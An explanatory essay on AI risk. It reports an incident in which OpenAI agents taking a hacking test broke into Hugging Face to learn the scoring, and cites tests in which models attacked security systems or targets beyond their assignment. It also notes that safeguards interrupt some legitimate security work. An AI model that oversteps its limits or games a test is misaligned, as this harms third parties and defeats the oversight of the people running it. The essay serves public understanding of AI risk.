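In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and that Astra was not involved. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a cybersecurity rating of High, below the top threshold, Critical, so a model can do real damage before it reaches that threshold.

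METR investigated the attack in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that their main purpose seemed to be learning how the test was scored. As far as its findings show, nobody had asked for the break-in and the agents were not seeking power. They were good at hacking and pursued a small goal without respecting the limits of the test, which was enough to harm a real company.

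The attack is poor evidence that such agents could keep control. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The company later deactivated the unreleased model and paused some of its training for two weeks. People could still switch the systems off, but the agents do not seem to have been trying to stay in control, so the incident can't show how well they would have done if they had tried. It is also worrying that OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents.

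OpenAI then tested whether its models tend to behave this way. It gave them very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

A model can pass every test in a limited set and still fail occasionally. One that misbehaves in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the launch, explaining that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

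AISI's tests soon gave a reason for that caution. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (TNW, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Astra therefore behaved better than its predecessor in one situation and worse in another. A tendency measured in one test may be as poor a guide to other situations as a skill is.

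### Power for the people who use it

A narrow system can give people power over others without having any itself. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2023 that Russian police had used facial recognition to identify and find him. Police can use a program that matches faces to help them make an arrest, even though the program can't hold a conversation or plan the arrest itself.

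The answers to the five questions are worrying for such a system. The user is willing and already has the cameras, officers and courts. The program has no tendencies of its own that would restrain it, and the people it identifies can do little to resist.

Systems like this can also make rulers less dependent on other people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers. The state relied on their continued cooperation, and any of them might have warned a neighbour or refused an order. Cameras and software can do part of that work with far fewer people. A government could use them to stay in power longer, but that would not make it dominant over the rest of the world.

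The companies' rules cover this danger less fully than they cover weapons. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power, including weapons, robotics and AI itself. Once AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic recommends that companies prevent even their most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, from using it to cause a catastrophe. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow all of it alone. OpenAI monitors most closely for harms that are immediate or impossible to repair, which may not include a slow tightening of political control. It also deals with persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

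### Two opposite errors

A system can have a dangerous skill even if it is bad at other things, so its weaknesses are not a reason to dismiss that skill. Toby Walsh may be right that Astra fails at things an eight-year-old can do. Those failures are a good argument against calling it AGI, but they are not evidence about whether it can find a flaw in a browser.

Epoch AI describes a related argument from sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is useful evidence about safeguards, defences and how many people want to cause one, but it is weak evidence about the model's cyber skill. A few months without a disaster also cannot rule out a rare one.

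The opposite mistake is to infer general superiority from one impressive score. Astra's 100% on a hacking test did not carry over to harder hacking tests, so it is hardly evidence that Astra would outwit a government. Alexandr Wang's remark that an atomic bomb is a homework problem compared with the Riemann Hypothesis has the same flaw. OpenAI notes that much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which mathematical ability does not provide.

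A clinic may leave its computers unprotected if it dismisses the threat, but a company that overestimates the threat may withhold tools that would help the clinic's defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work at first, including finding and repairing the flaws that an attacker would use.
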